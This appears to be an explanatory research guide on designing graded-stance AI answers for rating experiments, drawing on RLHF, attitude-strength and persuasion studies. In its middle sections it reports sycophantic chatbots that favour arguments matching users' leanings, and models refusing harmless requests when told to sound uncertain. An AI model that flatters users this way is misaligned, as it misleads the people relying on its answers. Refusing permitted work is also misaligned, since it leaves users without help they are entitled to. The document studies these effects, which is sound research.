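# Writing AI answers at graded strengths of stance for rating experiments

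## What is a stance-intensity ladder, and why do studies of AI answers need one?

A stance-intensity ladder is a set of answers to one question that take the same side but differ in how strongly they commit to it. If the question is whether a four-day workweek should become the standard, the mildest answer might lean slightly towards yes and the strongest might allow no doubt. The researcher keeps length, arguments and tone as constant as possible. Researchers who study AI systems can ask people to rate these answers and see how approval or trust changes as the stance becomes firmer.

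Complete ladders of this kind are rare in published work. Most existing collections of political arguments sort texts into categories, and *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) describes continuous measures of stance as relatively unexplored. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related experiments, such as those on chatbots that flatter users or seek their friendship, and applies to stance only by analogy.

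### From a rating to a trained model

A person rating AI answers may score one answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), press a thumbs-up button, or read two answers to the same prompt and mark which is better and by how much. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this last format the most common for collecting preferences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's book, has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers. No human needs to read these answers, because the reward model replaces the raters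 in this step.

The reward model learns from pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. If the two scores are *r*(chosen) and *r*(rejected), the predicted probability that a rater picks the chosen answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)])),

which is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Some early projects asked raters how much better the preferred answer was, on an eight-point scale, but as Lambert notes, the developers still reduced this to a binary signal before training. A narrow preference and an overwhelming one then count the same.

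Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer in favour of the four-day week to an equally well-written answer against it. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in favour of the first. The gap is the same whether those 60 people admired the reasoning, shared the opinion or found the other answer too blunt. Developers who train a language model on that score push the model towards the majority's side, and may believe they are improving its quality.

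Researchers can't check ratings of answers to contested questions against a correct answer, as they can with factual questions, and raters' agreement with an answer affects how they judge its quality. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that users saw assistants that shared their opinions as more competent, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that one-sided answers with approval of around 0.75 on a 0–1 scale from people on their own side got less than 0.5 from the other side. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement between raters as noise or signal.

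A low rating for a one-sided answer is ambiguous. The rater may reject the side, or may accept it but dislike how strongly the answer favors it. A stance-intensity ladder separates these two reasons by keeping the side fixed and varying only the strength of the stance.

### Terms and an example

*Stance direction* is the side an answer takes on a stated question, which can be for, against or neither. *Stance intensity* is how strongly the answer commits to its side, on a dimension the researcher has defined beforehand. A *level* is one step of the ladder, and several answers may represent it.

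The table outlines a five-level ladder on the four-day week. The sentences are invented, and each would close a longer answer.

| Level | Working label | Closing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight | A four-day week might, on balance, be the better standard. |
| 2 | Mild | A four-day week would probably be the better standard. |
| 3 | Moderate | A four-day week would be the better standard. |
| 4 | Strong | A four-day week would clearly be the better standard. |
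| 5 | Extreme | A four-day week would, beyond any doubt, be the better standard. |

All five sentences favour the same policy, and only their certainty increases from one to the next. Ideally, the rest of the answer, including its reasons and examples, would stay identical.

These labels record the *requested intensity*, the strength of stance the researcher asked for. A separate quantity, *perceived extremity*, is where readers place an answer between the two ends of the issue, for instance on a scale from 0 (completely against) through 50 (neither) to 100 (completely for). A ladder is *calibrated* when the researcher has measured where its levels fall on such a scale and so knows the distances between them.

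Readers may not recognize even the ideology that a model was asked to express. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), ten annotators labelled 500 articles that seven language models had written, each in response to a prompt for a specific ideological stance. The annotators' majority label matched the prompt in 75% of cases. Intensity is a finer distinction than ideology, so a researcher has little reason to assume that readers will notice the difference between a "mild" answer and a "moderate" one.

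### What a for/against comparison misses

In the simplest study of stance, raters see one answer for a proposal and one against it, but nobody has measured the intensity of either answer. The following invented figures give mean approval, from 0 to 100, for the five answers in favour of the four-day week, in three ways the same panel might respond.

| Pattern | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
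|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Flat, then a threshold | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Moderate peak | 70 | 76 | 80 | 68 | 50 |

Suppose the answer against the four-day week scores 65 with this panel. If approval of the answer in favour falls steadily with each level, that answer wins at level 1, ties at level 2 and loses from level 3 upwards. A researcher who happened to write a level-1 answer would report that people prefer AI answers in favour of the four-day week, and a colleague who wrote a level-4 answer would report the opposite, because the two wrote their answers at different strengths.

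Adding a second strength on the same side is of limited help. A researcher who tests only levels 1 and 5 gets 70 and 50 in every row of the table, even though the rows lead to different practical advice. Under a steady fall, any increase in firmness lowers approval. With a threshold, an AI system could be quite firm without losing approval, as long as it stops before level 5. With a moderate peak, it would lose approval by taking too weak a stance. A third level in the middle tells these particular rows apart (60, 70 or 80), but a threshold could still lie anywhere between levels 3 and 5, a range that the fourth level narrows.

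Ratings sometimes rise and then fall as intensity increases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to a calibrated ladder. The researchers made five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding or subtracting an adjustable amount of a learned pattern in the model's internal activations. Before the main study, 297 people judged the versions. Perceived relationship-seeking rose with the amount in a linear trend, while the coherence of the language showed no significant trend. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. On average, the warm versions scored 7.4 points higher for engagement than the cold ones. But appeal peaked at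 a moderate setting and dropped at the most intense one, which a comparison of the two extremes could not have revealed. Warmth showed no overall advantage in helpfulness ratings, so the shape of a curve also depends on which quality people are asked to rate.

This finding is about warmth and does not predict that ratings will peak at a moderate stance. Two experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and flatter them, show how uncertain such guesses are. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version across 30 decision tasks. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable,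 and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point". That may be right, but a bliss point is a peak, and with only two levels they could observe only a decline. They would have seen the same result if people most liked a chatbot with no sycophancy.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did include a lower level. They used instructions to create "objective", "soft-sycophantic" and "hard-sycophantic" chatbots, alongside a baseline without special instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three policy topics with one of the four. Participants rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than all the others, while the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly on these measures. Ratings therefore seem to rise from the objective version to the baseline and then level off, with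 no fall at the hard-sycophantic level. The tasks and models differed, so the two results need not conflict. The main lesson for planning a study of stance is that the shape of the curve has to be measured.

### Why labels do not establish order or spacing

Labels such as "slight", "moderate" and "extreme" may not produce answers in the intended order or at roughly equal steps. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, showed this for one small language model, Claude Haiku. Tabach asked the model to increase the time a team spends on innovation, using ten different intensity words, and recorded the share it set. The ten words produced only five distinct medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, while "moderately", which should be stronger, led to 45%. "Drastically" and "dramatically" both led to 70%. The results also depended on the starting point,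 since all ten words produced a median of 80% when the prompt gave a current share of 75%.

Tabach's task used numbers rather than written opinions, and he had no human ratings of the ten words to compare with the output. But a researcher who asks a model for a "moderately" strong answer also relies on it to translate a vague word into an amount. In the earlier research that Tabach reviews, people tended to keep vague expressions in the same order but varied in the numbers they attached to them, so they seem to handle order better than distance.

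Naveed and Fain's benchmark tests of their chatbots suggest the same for longer instructions. The hard-sycophantic version accepted the user's framing of a situation in 71.6% of responses, and the soft one in 58.8%. The two validated the user almost equally often (94.32% and 94.31%). On a third measure, the baseline even scored slightly higher than the hard-sycophantic version. After users said that they liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons without a tie, against 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic version. Whether "hard" exceeded "soft", and by how much, depended on the behaviour measured.

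### What order permits, and what spacing adds

If a panel of readers has confirmed only the order of the five levels, the researcher can still say which level raters liked best and whether approval ever rises as the answers get stronger. The researcher can also safely report a peak at a moderate level, because changing the sizes of the gaps between levels cannot turn a peak into a steady fall. Rank correlations, such as the Spearman coefficient that Tabach used, also require only the order.

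Order does not support claims about rates. "Each step costs five points of approval" means little if the steps differ in size, and the same goes for the claim that approval drops suddenly. To see why, imagine that approval really falls by half a point for every point of perceived extremity. Two ladders, one even and one uneven, would then give these results:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
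|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even ladder: perceived extremity | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Even ladder: approval | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Uneven ladder: perceived extremity | 55 | 57 | 59 | 61 | 95 |
| Uneven ladder: approval | 70 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 50 |

For the uneven ladder, a plot of ratings against level number is nearly flat, then drops sharply between levels 4 and 5. This pattern comes entirely from how the answers were written, though it looks like a threshold in people's tolerance. A regression that codes the levels as 1 to 5 has the same problem, because it assumes that all the steps are equal.

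If the researcher plots approval against the measured perceived extremity of each answer, the illusion disappears and the uneven ladder gives a straight line again. The researcher can then estimate how much approval changes per point of extremity, and test whether the curve bends and roughly where. The distances between steps therefore need to be known, but they do not have to be equal. Even spacing is still worth the effort because the uneven ladder has no answers between 61 and 95, so the researcher cannot see how approval changes within that range.

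### How a ladder can fail

A ladder can go wrong in three ways:

- Readers do not perceive the levels as different. A flat curve may then mean only that raters saw the same answer several times.
- The levels differ, but at unequal distances that the researcher has not measured, so that slopes and thresholds may be artefacts.
- The levels differ in something besides stance. Naveed and Fain acknowledge a problem of this kind in their own experiment: their instructions did not vary agreement separately from warmth and tone, so they cannot tell which of these moved the ratings.

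## What changes in an answer when its stance becomes stronger?

A researcher who asks a writer or a model for "a stronger stance" doesn't specify what should become stronger. The table shows five features that could change, using invented sentences on whether the United States should have a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The words that make the difference are in bold.

| Feature | Weaker version | Stronger version |
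|---|---|---|
| Policy position | **Large** employers should pay at least $15 an hour. | **All** employers should pay at least $15 an hour. |
| Certainty | **Perhaps** all employers should pay at least $15 an hour. | **Without question,** all employers should pay at least $15 an hour. |
| Room for counterarguments | All employers should pay at least $15 an hour, **although some would cut hours**. | All employers should pay at least $15 an hour. |
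| Emotional or moral language | All employers should pay at least $15 an hour, because lower wages are **hard to live on**. | All employers should pay at least $15 an hour, because lower wages are **a disgrace**. |
| Attribution | **Supporters argue that** all employers should pay at least $15 an hour. | All employers should pay at least $15 an hour. |

The changes in the table are hard to make separately. Removing the counterargument also makes the answer shorter and less informative. Calling low wages a disgrace adds a moral criticism of the employers who pay them, which a reader may reject while agreeing with the policy.

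Attribution needs care because it can affect the direction of a stance. "Supporters argue that..." reports a position without adopting it, so an answer made only of such sentences may take neither side. A ladder that begins with attributed claims and ends with plain assertions would therefore change direction as well as intensity. Even "Supporters have no doubt that..." expresses only the supporters' certainty and doesn't commit the answer to their position.

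*Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, an article on persuasion research, recommends that researchers define how messages differ by the text's features rather than its effects on readers. For a ladder of graded answers, that means writing down which words will change before asking anyone how strong the answers seem.

### Extreme, certain and strong attitudes

Two of these features have names in attitude research. The *extremity* of an attitude is its distance from neutral, and its *certainty* is how sure the person is of it. One person may want every employer to pay $15 but feel unsure about it, while another wants the rule only for the largest companies and has no doubts. *Attitude strength* is a broader term, which the review *Attitude Strength: What's New?* (2023) uses for what makes attitudes durable and impactful. So a strongly worded answer doesn't necessarily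 express a strong attitude in this sense, or produce one in the reader.

Krosnick and colleagues (1993), in *Attitude Strength: One Construct or Many Related Constructs?*, tested whether attributes of an attitude such as extremity, certainty, importance, knowledge and intensity are all the same thing. In three studies they used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying factors that could explain why measures correlate. Some of the attributes were strongly related, but most were not, and they concluded that it makes most sense to treat all of them as distinct.

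*Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* used factor analyses to reduce involvement, certainty, importance, knowledge and extremity to two factors: commitment to one's position, and embeddedness, the link between an attitude and a person's self-concept and values. People high on either factor had stronger intentions to act, but the two factors were associated with different forms of resistance.

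This disagreement is about which attributes occur together in people, but a writer can still vary them independently in a text. However, if extreme views and great certainty often come from the same people, readers may infer confidence from an answer that merely proposes a sweeping policy. This is a guess, since neither study tested AI answers, but it is a good reason to ask readers about position and certainty separately.

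Certainty has at least two parts. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, distinguished clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, from correctness, the sense that the attitude is valid. In an AI answer, "My view on this is clear" would express clarity, and "This is certainly the right policy" would express correctness. If a graded series of answers switches from one to the other partway through, the kind of certainty changes as well as its degree.

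### A worked example

Here is a small ladder that varies only the policy position. The question is still whether the United States should have a $15 minimum wage. Each answer has three sentences, and the last two never change:

> A full-time worker on that wage earns about $31,200 a year before tax. Some employers would respond by raising prices or cutting hours.

The first sentence states the policy:

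| Level | First sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States should require **employers with at least 10,000 workers** to pay $15 an hour or more. |
| 2 | The United States should require **employers with at least 1,000 workers** to pay $15 an hour or more. |
| 3 | The United States should require **employers with at least 100 workers** to pay $15 an hour or more. |
| 4 | The United States should require **employers with at least 10 workers** to pay $15 an hour or more. |
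| 5 | The United States should require **all employers** to pay $15 an hour or more. |

Each level covers every employer that the level below it covers, plus others, so the order of the policies follows logically. The spacing between levels still has to be measured, since readers may see little difference between a threshold of 10,000 workers and one of 1,000, but a large difference between a threshold of 10 workers and no exemption.

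The shared sentences have to fit all five policies. "Most low-paid workers would get a raise" might suit level 5 but would be doubtful at level 1. For the same reason, the example varies coverage rather than the wage, because a different wage would change the $31,200 figure. The writer could instead have varied how soon the law takes effect, from in ten years to immediately.

Even in this ladder, the levels differ in more than strength of stance, because changing the policy always adds some new content. Level 1, for example, singles out very large companies, which may please people who distrust big business but have no particular view on wages.

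Certainty is easier to isolate. These three versions keep the policy of level 3 and the same closing sentences:

| Certainty | First sentence |
|---|---|
| Low | **Perhaps** the United States should require employers with at least 100 workers to pay $15 an hour or more. |
| Medium | The United States should require employers with at least 100 workers to pay $15 an hour or more. |
| High | **Without question,** the United States should require employers with at least 100 workers to pay $15 an hour or more. |

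The medium version has no bold words because a plain statement already sounds fairly confident. All three versions propose the same law for the same employers.

Combining the five positions with the three degrees of certainty would give 15 answers. Two of them show why "stronger" needs a definition. One would begin "Perhaps the United States should require all employers...", and another "Without question, the United States should require employers with at least 10,000 workers...". The first proposes a more far-reaching law, but the second expresses more confidence. Readers who have to place both on a single scale from "completely against" to "completely for" must decide how much each feature counts, and they may decide differently.

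Certainty words can also be hard to rank. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge model to score assertiveness from 0 to 1, defined as how strongly and confidently a statement presents its arguments. The prompt's examples rank "almost certain" above "very good chance", which few people would dispute, but also "chances are slight" above "highly unlikely", which many readers might reverse. "Perhaps", no marker and "without question" are far enough apart that their order seems safe. For a scale with five degrees of certainty, the researcher would need to test the words in between.

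### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

The best-known experiment on assertive wording in AI answers, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook mistakes. Five now-obsolete models, including Llama 2 13B and Cohere's Command 52B, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered "how to" questions.

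To vary the tone, the researchers placed a preamble, a short instruction that raters could not see, before the request. The low-assertiveness preamble asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if the model did not know the topic. The high-assertiveness preamble told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Two other preambles asked for simple or complex language, and the baseline had no added preamble.

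Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 resulting answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the preambles might also have changed how many errors the models really made, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error and treated their own judgements as the expert standard. The rates of factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused, were as follows:

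| Condition | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Experts found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at 57% of the experts' rate for the cautious answers, 21% for the baseline and 9% for the assertive answers. They also missed more inconsistencies with the request in the assertive answers, reporting 2.6% against the experts' 19.3%, compared with 8.5% against 14.6% for the cautious answers.

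The expert rates are based on few answers. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five conditions, each condition had about 60, so one answer would change a rate by 1.7 points, and the expert rates for the baseline and assertive answers would differ by only two or three answers. The gap between the crowd's rates and the experts' is much larger, and it widens with assertiveness for both kinds of error.

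For a stance ladder, the preambles' side effects matter as much as the main result. The low-assertiveness preamble raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The requests were harmless, so the likely cause is the instruction to act uncertain and uninformed. A researcher who built the mildest level of a ladder this way would lose about a quarter of the answers, and the remaining ones might cover easier questions. A later section covers the more familiar problem of refusals at the extreme end of a ladder.

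The remaining answers also differed in content. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may explain why the experts found fewer errors in them. When Hosking and colleagues asked Command 52B how to make sloe gin, the baseline recipe began with pricking the berries and putting them in a jar with sugar and spices, while the assertive recipe involved boiling them with sugar and water. In the cautious answer, the model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A person comparing these answers would be rating the recipes as well as the tone.

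Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causal direction is unclear, since people may also perceive a good answer as a confident one. A single question asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, which combined two qualities, and raters tended to score answers in simple language lower on it. None of the tasks involved a contested political question, but the result still applies to the factual claims in a political answer. For example, readers of a very certain answer about the minimum wage may be less likely to notice a wrong figure.

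### What later work adds

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* also offered preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At a given level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models, but the models differed in many other respects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and judge models both favored vague answers more than human annotators did. An answer can be vague without hedging, as in "Many factors affect wages," so training on such scores could make a system sound surer of itself without making it more committed to a side.

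Other studies have looked at how confident wording affects readers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern from missed errors to excessive reliance, and from English to other languages. Its annotators agreed fairly well about how certain an answer sounded, with an individual annotator matching the agreed category 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. The annotators had passed a qualifying test, so ordinary participants may agree less.

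Judge models respond to confident wording too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers sound more confident and measured how far the verdicts moved. With an ordinary judging procedure, the probability of the outcome shifted by 0.04 to 0.11 toward the more confident answer. The shift was at most 0.02 with the most resistant procedure and 0.08 to 0.14 with the least resistant.

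The 2025 paper *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* argues that assertiveness is two features inside a model rather than one. If that is right, an instruction to "be more assertive" could add emotional language to one answer and firmer reasoning to another, and a researcher who meant to vary only certainty would have to check for both.

### Separating confidence from detail

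Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, came closer to changing one feature at a time. They varied how much detail an AI answer gave (low or high) and how confident it sounded (low, medium or high). Each of the 304 participants, all in the United States, saw all six combinations and completed 12 fact-checking trials and 12 trials on opinions taken from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debating controversial views.

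Wu and colleagues defined both features by what the text contained. A low-detail answer had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail answer had two or more of each. Low-confidence answers contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence answers contained phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence answers had neither. A language model produced the low- and high-confidence versions by rewriting the medium one, with the aim of leaving content and detail unchanged. (Whether such rewrites really leave the rest alone is a question for a later section.)

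In every trial, participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, read the AI answer and then marked their belief again. The slider had no midpoint, so they had to take a side. Wu and colleagues measured whether people changed sides and how many points they moved towards the side of the AI answer. The estimated effects were:

| Comparison | Odds of changing sides | Extra movement towards the AI answer's side |
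|---|---|---|
| High detail instead of low | 2.4 times as high | 3.7 points |
| Medium confidence instead of low | 2.1 times as high | 5.8 points |
| High confidence instead of low | No significant effect | 3.4 points |

(The odds come from the reported coefficients of 0.87 and 0.76, since e^0.87 is about 2.4 and e^0.76 about 2.1.)

Plain statements therefore moved people more than hedged ones, and "undoubtedly" seemed to take away some of the gain. People also moved against the AI answer's side more often when it hedged, in 22.7% of low-confidence trials compared with 17.6% of medium-confidence trials. The evidence that medium confidence moved people more than high confidence is weaker, because the reported tests compare each only with low confidence. On the slider, the medium and high estimates differ by 2.4 points and each has a standard error of about 1.2, so the drop could be partly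 chance.

These results should also be applied to political answers with some caution. The statistical model assumes that confidence has the same effect on factual claims and opinions, though participants changed their views less on opinions (10.9 points on average) than on factual claims (15.4). The study measured belief change, and people would not always rate a persuasive answer highly. Participants also misread which side the AI answer took in 9.8% of trials, at similar rates for all three levels of confidence. Researchers studying stance intensity should therefore expect some readers to get even the direction wrong.

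### One feature or a realistic bundle?

If an edit changes only one feature of an answer, the researcher can attribute a difference in ratings to that feature. But the edited answers can sound odd. For example, the minimum-wage answer that begins "Without question" expresses total certainty about a policy limited to employers with at least 10,000 workers, then ends on an objection it never addresses. Few advocates write like that. Raters may mark the answer down because it seems incoherent, and the researcher could mistake this for a dislike of certainty.

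When people try to persuade, they tend to change several features of their language together. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren showed 1,285 people a product from Amazon and asked them to write a five-star review. Some were asked to persuade readers to buy the product, and others simply to describe its good features. The two sets of reviews were equally positive, but the research article, *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, reports that the intention to persuade shifted people's language towards emotion. These were product reviews by human writers, but the result suggests that a natural-sounding strong answer will often be more emotional as well. A set of graded answers that holds emotion constant at every strength may therefore test answers that people rarely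 encounter.

When several features of an answer change together, a difference in ratings can't be attributed to any one of them. Suppose a researcher compares a hedged answer that has little detail with a definitive answer that has more facts and citations, and attributes the difference to confidence. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between confidence and detail, so adding their estimates of 3.4 points for high confidence and 3.7 for high detail gives a rough combined effect of 7.1 points. More than half of the effect the researcher attributed to confidence would come from the detail.

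Anyone who wants to act on the ratings needs to know what caused them, and a bundled comparison doesn't show this. Suppose a bundled level-5 answer scores 20 points lower than the level-1 answer. If 15 of those points come from the missing counterargument and 5 from the policy itself, a developer could restore the counterargument, keep the policy and recover most of the loss. If the policy accounts for 15 points, restoring the counterargument would recover only 5.

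Whether to change features together or separately should depend on the study's purpose. Changing them together is a better test of how people would react to an openly partisan chatbot, because such a chatbot would probably change its policies, tone and use of counterarguments together. A study meant to advise a developer on which words to change has to vary the features separately. Testing every combination of the five features in the first table would take 32 answers even with only two versions of each, so most studies will have to settle for two or three features.

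It takes less work to build the main ladder on one feature and add one answer at the top that combines the level-5 policy with the certainty, emotion and one-sidedness of real advocacy. If raters score this answer about the same as the plain level-5 answer, the added features probably matter little for that question, although their effects could have cancelled out. If raters score it much lower, the researcher can add the features to the plain answer one at a time until the drop appears.

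## Should the answers be written by hand, generated by a model, or edited from real output?

When the answers should differ in only one feature, it usually works best to have a model generate one answer and a person change a few words to produce the other levels. Generating every answer with a model makes more sense when researchers need hundreds of texts or want to know how people react to typical AI output.

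### Generating every answer: the PARETO study

Stray and colleagues generated all the answers for their study of political neutrality, which produced a dataset named PARETO. They wanted to know whether an AI answer can win high and roughly equal approval from both sides of an issue. They didn't build a ladder, but much of their procedure would suit one:

1. They chose 20 US policy issues on which people's values differ, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. One survey question per issue defined a "for" side and an "against" side.
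2. For each issue they collected ten user prompts, nearly all from Reddit posts. Two were strongly for the policy, two for, two neutral, two against and two strongly against, which made 200 prompts in total.
3. Each prompt received eight answers, or 1,600 overall. Five models each gave a default answer. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for the policy, an answer against it and a balanced answer.
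4. They recruited 7,434 people in the United States, who each rated four answers on four different issues. Participants saw the user's prompt but did not know which model had answered it or what instructions it had received.

For a default answer, the only instruction was to write 150 words with light formatting. For a one-sided answer, GPT-5.4 had to argue in 150 words from the perspective of people who approve of the policy or people who oppose it. It also had to state arguments as facts instead of attributing them to "supporters", and leave out disclaimers about having no personal opinions. For a balanced answer, GPT-5.4 condensed the two one-sided answers to the same prompt into four paragraphs: an opening, a short version of each side at equal length, and a closing on the trade-offs. The "for" paragraph came first in half of the balanced answers.

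The one-sided answers therefore differ from the default answers in certainty and attribution as well as in direction. That was acceptable for a study of neutrality. In a ladder, every level should have the same instructions on certainty and attribution unless one of them is the feature that varies.

Stray and colleagues removed bold type, italics and large headings from the answers so that participants would judge the content and not the layout. They regenerated an answer only for a fault in presentation, for example if it was too long to display or if a balanced answer gave the two sides different numbers of lines. If ten attempts failed, they added a firmer word limit to the instruction. They did not reject answers for being weak or mild.

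This rule suits a study of what models typically write, but a ladder also requires rejecting answers that miss their intended level. Models often soften strong answers, as a later section explains, and an answer that reads like level 3 can't be used at level 5. The researcher can set a rule in advance for rejecting such answers and publish the number of attempts each accepted answer took, as Stray and colleagues did. If level 5 needed twenty attempts and level 3 needed one, the level-5 answers are unusual output for that model, and readers of the study should know this.

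Participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response". On the 0–1 scale used here, 0.5 means neither agreement nor disagreement. The averages over all 20 issues were as follows:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
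| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, people rated their approval of a balanced answer only 0.06 points lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. The gap varied between issues and was much larger for conservatives on abortion, so results on one issue don't reliably predict results on another.

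These figures can't show how approval changes with the strength of a stance, because the answers had sides but weren't graded by strength. The five grades, from "strongly for" to "strongly against", applied to the users' prompts. For example, a question about how a $15 minimum wage would benefit anyone was graded "against", and it received all eight kinds of answer, including one in favour. We still don't know how people would rate an answer that leans only slightly to their side.

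A researcher could adapt the one-sided instruction for a ladder by adding a sentence that specifies the content of each level, such as which employers the law should cover. Tabach's experiment with intensity words suggests that an instruction to argue "moderately strongly" would be less reliable.

### The choice of model

Some models express a requested stance more recognizably than others. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, the 75% match between readers' labels and the requested ideology was an average over seven models. A model wrote each of the 500 articles from an economic news headline. The ten annotators, all postgraduate researchers, labelled each article socialist, neutral or capitalist without knowing what the model had been told to write. Words such as "socialism" had been replaced with "BLANK", so the annotators had to rely on tone, values and emphasis.

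The match for each model was as follows:

| Model | Majority label matched the request |
|---|---|
| Phi | 87% |
| Llama | 84% |
| GLM | 80% |
| Mistral | 78% |
| Qwen | 74% |
| Command | 64% |
| Gemma | 63% |

Random guessing would give about 33%. If each model wrote about 71 of the articles, each percentage has a standard error of roughly five points, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. The 24-point gap between Phi and Gemma is too large to be due to chance. All seven were small models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The masked words also made the task harder than ordinary reading.

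A researcher who generates a ladder should therefore take the model's writing habits into account. In PARETO, GPT-5.4 wrote all the one-sided and balanced answers, so their ratings partly reflect its style of argument. Using two or three models helps, provided that each model writes every level. If one model wrote the mild answers and another the strong ones, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of the stance from the effect of the model.

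### Writing by hand: FairFund-Bench

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 language models for bias in allocating aid money, using requests for aid that Lukk wrote by hand. Each request came from an invented person who needed money for medical care, rent or education. Lukk wrote them by hand mainly because requests generated by a language model might have contained the same biases Lukk was testing for, and because real appeals never come in matched sets that differ only in why the person needs help.

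The first reason matters less when people rate the answers, though it still applies if a similar model checks the answers' strength. The second reason applies directly to ladders, because an archive of chatbot conversations is unlikely to contain the same answer at five strengths.

One of Lukk's rent appeals shows how much control a writer has. The opening explains that the person needs a car to get to work, and the closing says they are two months behind on rent. Only the middle paragraph, about why they have no car, changes. It gives no reason, or it describes an accident, repairs the person put off, or a crash and a drink-driving charge, with or without counselling afterwards. But the length still varies with the content. The version with no stated reason has 110 words, and the one with the drink-driving charge and counselling has 144.

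To make the appeals realistic, Lukk drew on 1,291,163 US campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe when deciding the length of the texts, the 15 situations and the features every appeal would share. Lukk also consulted up to five real campaigns for each combination of need and cause, but did not copy any of their text.

This calibration has limits. Between 54% and 57% of the real campaigns ended with thanks, depending on the type of need, and Lukk used this to justify a fixed closing in every written appeal, which makes the written set more uniform than the real one. Only 5% of real education campaigns blamed an outside cause, and Lukk notes that the written appeals that do this sound less natural. A writer of AI answers may have the same trouble with the most extreme level, since there will be few real examples.

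PARETO's 1,000 default answers could serve as a similar guide. A writer could count how often models concede a counterargument or end with a compromise, then decide which of these features every level should share. The answers would not show how long models naturally write, because the instruction set the length at 150 words.

Lukk acknowledges that one author's choice of words may explain part of the results. Averaging over 15 separately written situations reduces this risk, but the same person wrote all of them. In a ladder, the author may write some levels better than others. Someone who strongly supports a four-day week may find vivid examples for level 5 and dull ones for level 1, so that ratings rise for reasons unrelated to stance. If a second writer with the opposite view also writes the full ladder, the researcher can check whether the two writers' rating curves have the same shape.

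### Editing a real answer

Editing starts with a model's answer, so most of the text is real AI output. The next two examples of light editing involve user prompts, so they apply to AI answers only by analogy.

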